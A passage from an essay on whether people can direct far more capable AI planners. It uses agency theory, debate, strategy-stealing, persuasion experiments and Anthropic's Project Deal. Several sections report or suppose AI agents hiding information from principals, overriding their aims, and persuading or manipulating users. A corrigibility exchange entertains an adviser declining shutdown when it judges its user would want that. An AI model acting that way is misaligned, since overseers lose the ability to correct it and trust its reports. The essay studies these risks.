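where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer half the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and otherwise still disagree. A judge who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would be right about 65% of the time without checking anything. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest, and residents who used this method with the planners would have to assume the same. Overseers can also read the steps a system writes as it reasons, but laboratories reported in 2026 that models' written reasoning was becoming less dependable for monitoring.

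### A fifty-year energy plan

Suppose that in 2026 the planners present the region with an energy plan for the years up to 2076. It runs to millions of pages and contains many different kinds of claim, including these:

| Claim in the plan | How residents could settle it |
|---|---|
| No line is overloaded in any of 10,000 listed weather conditions | Run the calculation now |
| No cheaper plan meets the same requirements | Check a certificate now, if there is one |
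| Half the region's transformers need replacing by 2040 | Inspect a sample now |
| Demand will double by 2050 | Wait and measure it |
| A severe blackout will occur less than once in 500 years | Wait, probably for centuries |
| Homes should come before data centres | Decide what matters more |
| Costs in 2076 should count as much as costs today | Decide what people owe to later generations |

A short argument can sometimes show that no plan is cheaper, without anyone comparing the alternatives one by one. Suppose the region needs 1,000 megawatt-hours and can buy up to 700 of them for £40 each and the rest for £60 each. The planners buy 700 at the lower price and 300 at the higher one, for £46,000. Buying everything at £60 would cost £60,000. The cheaper source saves £20 on each of at most 700 megawatt-hours, so it can save no more than £14,000, and no plan can cost less than £46,000.

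Mathematicians have proved that such a certificate exists for the best solution to any problem whose costs and limits are all linear, so that twice as much power, for example, costs twice as much. The certificate can be very long, but a computer can check it quickly. The guarantee does not cover all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a dam. For those, the planners might be able to prove only that no other plan would be more than 1% cheaper, which would probably satisfy most councils.

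Certificates depend on the facts that go into them, and someone has to check those facts in the physical world. If the planners had misreported the condition of 5% of the transformers, engineers who inspected 60 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. If only one report in 1,000 were false, the same inspection would have about a 6% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread errors but will usually miss a few errors in important places. The council would have to know which places were important, and it might have to ask the planners.

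Forecasts are different because the evidence needed to check them does not exist yet. The council could compare the planners' forecasts for next year with what happens and build up a record, but success at forecasting one year ahead is weak evidence about forecasts for the next fifty. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. Suppose the planners say the chance of a severe blackout is 0.2% a year, and the residents think it is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2%. The chance of ten years without a severe blackout is 98% if the planners are right and 82% if the true figure is 2%. Ten such years would therefore raise the residents' confidence in the planners' figure from 50% to only about 55%.

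The council could limit the damage from a bad forecast by approving the plan ten years at a time. This would work for solar panels, which the region can add gradually, but less well for a reservoir that permanently floods a valley. Even if bills were low in 2076, the council would not know whether another plan would have cut them further.

Some of the plan depends on what people value, which no proof or forecast can settle. Planners usually weigh later costs using a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less for each year it lies in the future. At 1% a year, £1 billion of damage in 2076 counts as about £610 million today, and at 4% it counts as about £140 million. The choice of rate depends partly on a factual question, how rich people will be in 2076, and partly on a judgement about what the living owe to people not yet born.

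The plan then has to use the rate the residents choose. A certificate that no cheaper plan exists is valid only for one way of counting costs, and a plan that is cheapest at 4% may be far from cheapest at 1%. If the residents chose 1% and the planners used 4%, every calculation could still pass its check. To catch this, someone would have to find the rate in the plan and compare it with the one the residents chose.

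## Directing agents who know more than their principals

A patient who cannot judge a heart surgeon's technique can still look up the hospital's survival rate, ask another surgeon for an opinion, and sue if the operation goes badly wrong. People also trust fund managers with their savings and officials with their water supply, though they know far less about the work. Some of these agents cheat or neglect the people they serve, but most patients are still better off with a surgeon than without one.

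According to the fourth premise, unaugmented humans could not direct posthuman agents, even with the help of AI systems. The residents of the imagined region would be in the patient's position whenever they could neither understand nor check a grid plan. Whether they could still get what they wanted would depend on whether the things that make ordinary delegation work would still work with a much larger gap in knowledge.

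### When the principal can only sign

A principal with formal authority can always overrule her agent, but doing so is unwise if the agent knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation and defines "real authority" as effective control over decisions, whoever has the formal right to make them.

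In the model, a principal and an agent have several projects to choose from, and at least one is so bad for the principal that she will not choose blindly. With probability E, she learns what every project would bring and picks the best one for her, which is worth B. Otherwise she learns nothing and approves whatever the agent proposes. The agent is informed with probability e, and he proposes his own favourite. In the simplest version, his favourite is also hers with probability a, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort to learn, her expected benefit is

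EB + (1 − E)eaB.

Suppose the council is the principal and the best grid plan is worth £100 million a year to the residents. The planners always know all the options, so e = 1. The council's expected benefit is then:

| Council's chance of learning the options (E) | Congruence of 0.9 | Congruence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £95 million | £75 million |
| 1% | £90.1 million | £50.5 million |

The fall in congruence costs the well-informed council £20 million and the badly informed one nearly £40 million. If the council learns nothing, its benefit is eaB, or £90 million in the first case and £50 million in the second. That benefit depends entirely on how much the planners know and how far they happen to want what the residents want.

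Aghion and Tirole's model also gives a value for the right to overrule. If E and e stay the same, a principal who gives the agent the final say loses eE(1 − a)B, because a veto matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. The veto is worth £500,000 a year to a council with a 1% chance of learning the options and a congruence of 0.5, but nothing to a council that never learns them.

This result depends on the assumption that the agent's proposal never leaves the principal worse off than having no project. If some plans would leave her worse off, even an ignorant principal can use her veto to demand evidence that the proposal is not one of them. For example, the council could refuse to sign until the planners supplied a certificate that no line would be overloaded. But the council has to be able to verify the evidence and to survive without a plan while it waits.

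A principal also loses control when she has too much to do. She approves more on trust if she supervises many agents, and she investigates less if a decision is urgent. Planners who thought 1,000 times faster than the councillors could create both problems at once. Aghion and Tirole find that firms should keep their managers somewhat overloaded, since subordinates show more initiative when managers have less time to overrule them. That benefit would matter less with AI planners that needed no encouragement to work.

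A well-informed agent may also have good reason to keep the principal ignorant. In the model, he helps her investigate only if the value to him of her favourite project, as a share of the value of his own, exceeds the probability that he is informed. An agent who is informed half the time will help if her favourite is worth 60% as much to him as his own, but one who is informed 99% of the time will help only if it is worth more than 99% as much. Very capable planners would therefore have a reason to hide information over even a slight disagreement.

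### What a biased adviser can convey

The council might keep the decision for itself and ask the planners only for advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed advice from an expert who knows the facts but wants a somewhat different outcome. The advice is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the expert faces no direct penalty for any statement and the listener cannot verify it.

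Suppose the amount of power for data centres that is best for residents is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 megawatts. The planners know the figure but want the data centres to have 50 megawatts more. If the council believed whatever number it heard, the planners would add 50. If the council expected this, it would subtract 50, the planners would add 100, and soon the council could learn nothing from exact figures.

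Vague statements can still be honest. The planners can tell the council which of three ranges contains the best figure, and the council can choose the middle of that range:

| What the planners say | What the council allocates |
|---|---|
| Below 133 megawatts | 67 megawatts |
| Between 133 and 467 | 300 megawatts |
| Above 467 | 733 megawatts |

If the best figure is 400, the planners want 450. They tell the truth because doing so gets them 300, which is 150 too few, while claiming the top range would get them 733, which is 283 too many.

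Three ranges are the most that a bias of this size allows. In general, if the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the adviser's bias is b, the adviser can distinguish p ranges only when

2bp(p − 1) < 1,

a condition that follows from the derivation in Dean (2017), *Cheap Talk*. With a bias of 5 megawatts in 1,000, the planners could distinguish ten ranges. With a bias of 250 or more, they could convey nothing useful. Completely opposed interests have the same effect, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

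The council in this example would do better to let the planners decide. Its typical error (the root mean square) would be 289 megawatts with no advice and 126 with the planners' three ranges. If the planners decided, they would miss the residents' ideal by exactly 50 megawatts. Even a modest bias can therefore make it sensible for the less informed side to give up its authority, as long as it knows that the bias is modest.

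More intelligence would not remove the limit, because the adviser in the model already knows everything relevant and the listener already reasons perfectly. The advice is coarse only because their aims differ. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that occasional random errors in the messages can help both sides a little by changing what the adviser gains from exaggerating, but the listener still never learns the exact truth.

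The model assumes that the listener knows the size of the bias. Residents who thought the planners wanted 5 extra megawatts for the data centres, when the planners wanted 200, would infer far too much from what they heard.

### Are smarter agents harder to direct?

Robin Hanson used agency theory to argue against one prominent fear about AI. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints. People gradually lose any real ability to influence the direction of society. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*

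Hanson accepted that principals can lose something by using agents. An agent earns an agency rent when he gets more than it should take to hire him, because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything he knows and does. Hanson thought these losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If the planners produced £100 million of benefits and kept £10 million, better planners might produce £200 million and keep £20 million, leaving the residents with £180 million instead of £90 million.

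He also pointed to a large body of research on what makes agents hard to direct, including hidden information, noisy measures of results, agents whom nobody can replace and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. But the research, he wrote, "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses they predict are modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would be better off with less capable ones.

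Aghion and Tirole's formula supports Hanson up to a point. A rise in e, the chance that the agent knows the options, always helps the principal if congruence stays the same. But planners who knew more might also find more ways to pursue their own aims. If e rose from 0.5 to 1 while congruence fell from 0.9 to 0.4, a wholly uninformed council's benefit would fall from £45 million to £40 million. Several of the causes he listed could also worsen as the cognitive gap grew, because posthuman planners would know more that the residents did not and might coordinate more easily.

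In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argue that economists have hardly studied the case that matters for AI, where the agent reasons better than the principal. Economists' models give the agent more information than the principal but usually assume that both reason equally well. After an extensive search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The existing theory can therefore hardly show that such a gap in reasoning is harmless.

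Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model without this assumption, in which a principal rewards a result without realising that the agent can achieve it by doing something terrible. The bad outcome follows so directly that economists may see little reason to study it. For instance, the council might pay the planners for every pound they cut from bills, expecting them to buy cheaper fuel. The planners could instead earn the bonus by neglecting cables that will fail after the contract ends.

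Hanson was not persuaded. In the comments, he wrote that people can attack any theory for its assumptions, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do. He thought that if this made a large difference, economists would have had good reason to model it. He also stressed that he was claiming only that the burden of argument lay with people who thought AI was a radically different case. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the claim that the research shows AI agents to be safe. But human agents are all roughly as intelligent as their principals, so ordinary experience may contain few examples of the failures at issue.

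The models usually assume enforceable contracts too. Carlier and Davidson thought this mattered less, because they expected people to stop using AI systems that broke their contracts. One reader doubted that people would notice the breaches in time. People would also need another way to get the work done.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents and leave people richer, while people's share of influence shrank. Whether the systems could turn those rents into a dominant share of resources would depend on the returns they earned by investing them.

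The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the example of the young monarch. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, he cited Edward V of England, who became king at twelve. Edward's protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions would punish for betraying their principals, and that agents do betray them when they can get away with it.

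A reader pointed out that stories about deposed children are a biased sample. Advisers have also overthrown plenty of adult rulers, so the useful question is whether child rulers lost their thrones more often. Nobody in the exchange had counted, but equal rates would suggest that a gap in judgement matters less than Armstrong's examples imply.

### Protections that need no expertise

Armstrong's objection draws attention to what restrains an agent. A person who hires a surgeon or a fund manager can observe some results, switch to a rival, leave, or sue in a court that can consult other experts. These restraints may not work if every grid planner and every judge is a posthuman mind.

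The residents' ability to judge visible results would probably survive best, because they could still notice that their homes were cold. They could also pay the planners for results. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus makes the agent recommend the principal's favourite project every time. If the planners stood to gain £30 million from their own favourite, a bonus of slightly more than £30 million would be enough, and the residents would keep nearly £70 million of the £100 million. In the 1980s, General Electric managed its established businesses in a similar way, with strict budgets and bonuses and little attention from headquarters. It supervised its high-tech businesses more closely because their results were harder to measure. The results of a fifty-year energy plan are also hard to measure, because most of them arrive long after the planners have collected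 their bonus.

Rival agents could limit what the planners took for themselves. Carlier and Davidson note that AI systems are easy to copy, so there might be more competition among them than among human experts. But a second opinion from a copy of the same planner would add very little. If three independent planners each had a 10% chance of missing a harmful clause, all three would miss it one time in 1,000, while three identical copies might all miss it one time in ten.

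The council could instead use one AI system to supervise the others. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar warn in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that the supervisor may face the same problem as the council, because the agents below it know things that it does not. This is harmless while the supervisor and the agents have the same aims, but can lead to deception when they do not.

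How well exit protects the residents depends on what leaving would cost. Aghion and Tirole describe principals who let an agent act and step in afterwards only if the loss exceeds the cost of reversing the decision. If the residents could take back the grid for £200 million, the planners could cause almost that much in losses before taking it back made sense. The cost of taking it back would rise as human engineers retired and nobody replaced them. Moving to another region would not help if similar planners ran every grid.

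Courts would change most. When a patient sues a surgeon, other surgeons can tell the judge what a competent one would have done. No human could give such testimony about the planners, and a posthuman judge would be one more agent whose aims the residents had to trust. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) regards agency law and the economic theory of agency as a robust framework for many of the problems AI agents create. A court can use this framework to decide what an agent owes a principal, but somebody still has to establish whether the agent delivered it.

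Unlike patients, the makers of AI agents can try to choose their agents' goals. A reader of Carlier and Davidson's post thought people would direct AI systems this way rather than through legal contracts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, successful training would raise congruence directly, and the council's ignorance would then do it little harm. But the council would have to know that the training had worked. In a comment below Hanson's post, the researchers Phelps and Ranson described a 2023 test in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's aims in a simple online shopping task. Those systems are now old, and the result mainly shows that a developer's intentions are not enough to establish congruence.

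### Trustees, shareholders and the Osage guardians

The law has long protected principals who know very little. A trustee holds property for someone else, often a child. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The judge ordered him to hand it over, along with the profits, although nobody had shown that he acted dishonestly.

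The rule protects children because it is easy to apply. A judge only has to find out who has the lease, not whether the trustee managed the market well. The rule could work the same way against a planner that put a power station in its own name. It would not apply to planners that gave data centres an extra 50 megawatts because they liked data centres, since no property would have changed hands improperly. The child also needed an adult to bring the case and a court that could enforce its order.

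Shareholders know more than children but often have little control. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders vote on mergers and elect directors, but the directors may follow the executives, who approve much of what their divisions propose. Few shareholders have good reason to investigate. If an inquiry would cost £10,000 and gain the company £500,000, a shareholder with 1% of the shares who paid for it would receive £5,000 and so lose £5,000.

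Small shareholders still do reasonably well in many companies, partly because other experts watch the managers. An investor who thinks a company is badly run can buy enough shares to replace its directors. If posthuman investors did this, small shareholders might get an excellent price for their shares, but they would keep little influence over the company, which the posthumans would now control.

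Members of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma had far less protection in the 1920s. They owned the oil under their land in common, and shares of the income had made many of them rich. The government treated many of them as incompetent to manage their money, and county courts appointed guardians, usually local white businessmen or lawyers. Officials decided who needed a guardian largely by ancestry rather than by testing anyone's ability.

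Some guardians sold goods to their wards at inflated prices, and others stole their money. David Grann's history *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) cites a government estimate that guardians stole at least $8 million directly from Osage accounts before 1925. Other people married or murdered Osage owners to inherit their shares.

The guardians had more legal power than the Osage, not more ability. Many owners understood what was happening to their money, but they could not dismiss a guardian or choose another, and the judges who heard their complaints had often appointed their own acquaintances as guardians. The case shows that understanding an agent's conduct does little to help people who have lost the power to stop it. Because the guardians' advantage was legal, the case is not evidence that smarter agents rob their principals.

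Some help came from outside the county after Osage leaders appealed to the federal government. In 1925, Congress barred people with no Native American ancestry from inheriting oil shares from members with at least half Osage ancestry. Residents who could no longer rely on their own courts would likewise need help from an authority that the planners did not control.

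## AI advisers and the people they advise

The residents might not need a distant legislature if they had their own AI systems, loyal to them and as capable as the grid planners. A resident who could not follow a 4,000-clause contract could have her own system read it, negotiate better terms and watch for breaches. According to this reply to the pessimistic argument, even if people could never match posthuman minds, they would not need to.

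### Copying the rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined that people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1%. His assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. This matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, while the AI may have had a fixed goal from the start.

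The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano expected people's AI systems to search for good strategies in the same way as a rival, rather than spying on it and imitating its moves, and to keep the proceeds for the people they served.

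The argument that people would keep their 99% depends on symmetry. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, players compete for shares of a fixed total, and the rules treat every player alike. Suppose there are 100 equal players, one of them is the rival, and the other 99 use the rival's method to choose their moves. Every player then expects the same share, which is 1% of the total, so the 99 together expect 99%.

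The 99 groups do not have to coordinate with one another. Taylor thought this important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the theorem guarantees people at most their proportional share. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, so one with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half. One reader noted that in some games even a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can get no more than half.

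A minority has no useful guarantee. Taylor described a game in which each player names one of k options, and those who name the most popular option split everything. The members of a majority can agree to name the same randomly chosen option, which an outsider has a 1/k chance of guessing. With 1,000 options, a bare majority's expected share is at least 99.9%. People can therefore rely on the symmetry argument only while they hold most of the resources.

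### What would have to be true

Taylor's theorem assumes that people know how the rival chooses its moves. She pointed out that this is harder than it sounds, because a good move depends on a player's circumstances, such as location. A data centre beside a power station might get cheap surplus electricity, but a village fifty miles away could not get the same deal just by making the same offer. People would have to copy the rival's method for turning circumstances into plans.

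A contest over real resources would have to meet several more conditions. People's AI systems would have to serve them as faithfully and capably as the rival pursued its own goals. It would have to be impossible to gain an advantage by destroying things or threatening to. People would have to be able to gather influence efficiently before deciding what to use it for. They would also have to avoid being misled about what they wanted, or even faithful systems would pursue someone else's aims.

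Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail:

| Possible failure | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems but not aligned ones | The most important failure |
| Later generations want different things | Common in history, but not a major worry |
| Institutions pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| A rival attacks people's bodies or the ecosystems they need | A possible advantage for the rival, though machines also depend on fragile infrastructure |
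| A rival changes what people want | Possibly worse than physical attack, because people will not want to cut themselves off from one another |
| Some values are easier to promote than others | More important than physical fragility |
| A rival threatens destruction to get a better bargain | Uncertain, but could be a big deal |
| A rival takes risks that people would avoid | Probably not a big deal |
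| Groups with simple goals cooperate more easily | Probably manageable |
| Influence over simulated worlds also matters | Very strange, with no obvious effect on the argument |
| People want things besides long-term influence | Probably minor, though he was not confident |

He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to reason with, as long as one then examines where it fails. He also used it to set a more modest goal for alignment research, which was to build AI systems that would let people keep up with unaligned rivals.

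The researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and did not fight among themselves, but he was puzzled about how they would reach that position. He mostly worried about people deploying AI systems without having solved alignment, in which case he expected the unaligned systems to get most of the resources. The starting figure can mislead because, as in the imagined region, the residents can own nearly everything while the planners run it. If the planners are unaligned, the residents do not direct most of their 99%.

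To illustrate the last failure on the list, suppose the rival spends its entire 1% on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99% that way because they also want warm homes and holidays. The rival then accounts for 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of all spending on influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that a majority might take back, for example by taxing savers.

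### Threats and sabotage

In Taylor's model the players cannot change the total, which is always 1, but a real electricity grid can be destroyed. Suppose a rival uses 10 of the region's 1,000 megawatts, the residents use the other 990, and the rival threatens to destroy the grid unless it gets 500. The residents would lose 490 megawatts by giving in. If they refuse, their expected loss is 990p megawatts, where p is the probability that the rival would carry out the threat. They therefore expect to lose less by giving in whenever p is above about 49%. The residents cannot usefully make the same threat, because carrying it out would lose them 990 megawatts and the rival only 10.

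The residents might refuse every threat on principle, so that nobody has a reason to make one. This works only against a rival that cares about the outcome and believes they would refuse. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely about AI safety, pointed out that some people want to end all life to end suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. The residents would have nothing to offer such a rival, and Christiano agreed that anyone who wants an empty universe has an advantage.

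Dai also described a rival that uses up things people later turn out to want. If it flooded valleys for cheap power, the residents' AI systems might flood more to keep up, and the residents might realise what the valleys meant to them only after the last one was flooded. He added that this would matter less if people worked out their goals before most resources were gone.

The symmetry argument also leaves out an advantage the residents have. As Christiano noted, a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. The council could forbid any one user from controlling enough equipment to bring down the grid, but it would have to know which equipment mattered and act before anyone made the threat.

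### An adviser that defers to its principal

Dai's main objection applies even if nobody makes threats. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. Dai argued that this conflicts with keeping up with a rival. An adviser that respects people's judgement will also go along with their mistakes, such as rejecting a good strategy because they do not understand it.

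Suppose a rival starts buying small companies that repair transformers, because it expects that whoever owns them in 2045 will decide whose power comes back first after a storm. The residents' adviser recommends the same plan, but the residents see only a poor return on some dull companies and refuse. The adviser must then either give up the strategy or buy the companies against their judgement. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might see that his opponent was getting better positions, but his only remedy would be to let a program of his own choose every move.

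Christiano answered that a person's instructions could be much more general, something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it". A resident can want that without knowing anything about transformers or which resources are valuable. If she accepts that rivals are probably gathering useful things, she will want her adviser to gather them too.

Christiano also distinguished the preferences people express from their preferences on reflection, which are roughly what they would want after thinking the matter through under good conditions. He thought an adviser should serve their preferences on reflection, and that even a wish to stay in control should be understood this way. People may be unable to tell whether they are in control, so an adviser that only kept them feeling in control would not give them what they wanted. On this view, the adviser may buy the repair companies if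 the residents would approve once they understood the reasons.

That answers Dai's objection but raises another. Another reader pointed out that reflection is meant to change people's minds, so someone whose AI system follows her reflective preferences will often be unhappy with it now. The resident may find her savings invested in companies she refused to buy, and may not recognise the purchase as her choice. Christiano replied that her actual preferences are what matter, and that she should prefer an adviser that satisfies them to any other kind. He admitted that no particular process of reflection is certain to reveal them. A given process might, for instance, produce a selfish version of her with values opposed to her own.

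The conflict is sharpest when someone wants to switch the adviser off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier definition of corrigibility required an AI system to tolerate being shut down. Dai asked what would happen if an adviser concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano thought designers might want to make advisers always accept correction as a safeguard, even if people would not prefer that on reflection. He also expected that an adviser that was well calibrated and understood people well would be right on average when it declined correction.

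A resident cannot easily tell whether she has such an adviser. Dai noted that the adviser would have to learn both what she wants now and how she wants to reflect, and that it might get either wrong. Christiano agreed that the main danger was an AI system not trying to do the right thing.

If the adviser judged the residents' considered wishes correctly, they would keep their effective influence, which depends on those wishes. But nobody can observe a considered wish directly, so when the resident asks about the repair companies, a faithful adviser and an unfaithful one can both tell her that she would agree if she knew more.

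She could test the adviser on smaller questions. For example, it could predict in writing what she will think of a new reservoir after she has studied it for a month, and she could open the prediction afterwards. If such predictions were usually right, that would be some evidence that it understood her. But she would have to study the reservoir without its help, since it could otherwise make the prediction come true by persuading her.

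### When advisers shape the wishes they serve

If an AI adviser's goal is to do whatever a resident wants, rivals have a new way to defeat it. They can change what she wants instead of harming her or outwitting the adviser. The adviser might also change her wishes itself if that is easier than satisfying them. In either case, she could end up content with an outcome she would have rejected on reflection.

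Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI systems have become in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared each group's effect with that of a non-political chat with an AI system.

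The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
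| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. AI's lead over the debaters narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points when Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group with the AI systems in its own experiment.

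Speed and length seem to explain most of this lead. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

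In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their views again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

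A temporary change of mind can have a permanent result if it comes just before a decision that is hard to reverse. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI system. Suppose 60% of the region's residents oppose a fifty-year grid plan, and the same share of them change their minds the day before a referendum. Support would rise from 40% to about 69%. Most of those who switched might oppose the plan again by the following summer, but the valley would already have been flooded.

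The residents would probably respond less strongly than the participants, who were paid volunteers and had agreed to a long conversation. Few voters would give a stranger 14 minutes. The human persuaders were all strangers too, and a friend or family doctor might be much harder for an AI system to beat. The experiments tested only text, and the researchers disabled pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders. Because the researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, the results measure what these systems can do when told to, and are only weak evidence of whether an adviser would manipulate its user without such an instruction.

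The finding about speed suggests a partial defence. The council could require AI advisers to send short messages at a human pace before a vote. The advisers would still be persuasive, since the slowed versions did as well as coached champions. Labelling messages as AI-generated may help less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research had not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

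There is much less evidence that AI help makes people harder to mislead. In these experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and others which found that talking to an AI system improves political knowledge as much as searching the internet does. So if AI teaches people about the grid, they may become slightly harder to sway. But Thomas Costello and his co-authors used conversations with AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories in one set of experiments and to increase it in another.

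None of the four experiments gave participants an AI adviser of their own, so nobody can tell from them how much the effect would have shrunk if a second system had checked each claim as it arrived. The residents would most want to know about that case, and it would be fairly cheap to test.

### Agents that bargain for people

Some economists think personal AI agents could help people by greatly reducing the cost of negotiating. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle many conflicts over resources by bargaining if it is clear who owns what and reaching an agreement costs little. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites work by Shahidi and others on a possible "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents cut these costs so far that people can make detailed agreements about almost anything.

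Suppose a new data centre would earn £2 million from a site where its noise would disturb 5,000 households, and each household would accept £200 to put up with the noise. Compensation would cost £1 million, leaving £1 million for the two sides to share. If lawyers charged £300 per household to negotiate, their fees of £1.5 million would exceed that gain, so there would be no deal. If AI agents did the work for £1 per household, the fees would be £5,000. Each household could also get its own terms, such as silence after ten at night instead of money.

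*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes something similar for writers and artists. Each would keep their work in a personal data store, and an AI agent would set the terms on which others could use it. The paper also warns of "agentic market failures", new ways for markets to go wrong when agents do the trading.

Even perfect AI agents could not bargain away all the harm from automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers giving each worker an AI agent to negotiate with an employer that wants to automate jobs. If automating a task saves the firm £30,000 and the agent wins £10,000 in severance pay, the firm gains only £20,000 and will automate less. But some of the harm falls on other firms, through the market for their products, and those firms are not part of the negotiation. A deal among all the firms could cover this harm in principle, but with so many firms,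 each has a reason to stay out and let the others pay. The economist Ronald Coase accepted that bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved.

These proposals also assume that people have agents about as good as those on the other side. Anthropic tested what happens when they do not. In December 2025 it gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models trade the employees' belongings for a week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and at what price. The agents then closed deals without asking for approval. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic says it wanted to know whether stronger models would have an advantage.

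Anthropic ran four versions of its Project Deal market. In two of them, according to TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents got better prices, and the people with weaker ones did not notice their disadvantage. The experiment was small, with little at stake, and all the participants were colleagues at one company. Researchers are now building harder tests, such as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which evaluates personal agents that bargain under pressure from institutions.

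People who do not notice a disadvantage have no reason to ask for a better agent. Suppose the residents' agents make 10,000 deals with the data centres, and each deal gives the residents £45 and the data centres £55. The residents gain £450,000 and are probably pleased. The data centres gain £550,000, and can spend some of the extra £100,000 on better agents for the next round. The symmetry argument could fail in this way without any threats or lies, because the 99 groups would be copying the rival with weaker tools.

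The council could buy every household the same model that the data centres use. That would help with prices, but one company's model would be negotiating for both sides. Writing about persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues say that when everyone has equal access to the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that build them, since those companies decide what their models will and will not argue for. A supplier could similarly make its agents bargain slightly less hard over electricity, and every household would have the same weakness.

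## Would human owners keep their share of resources?

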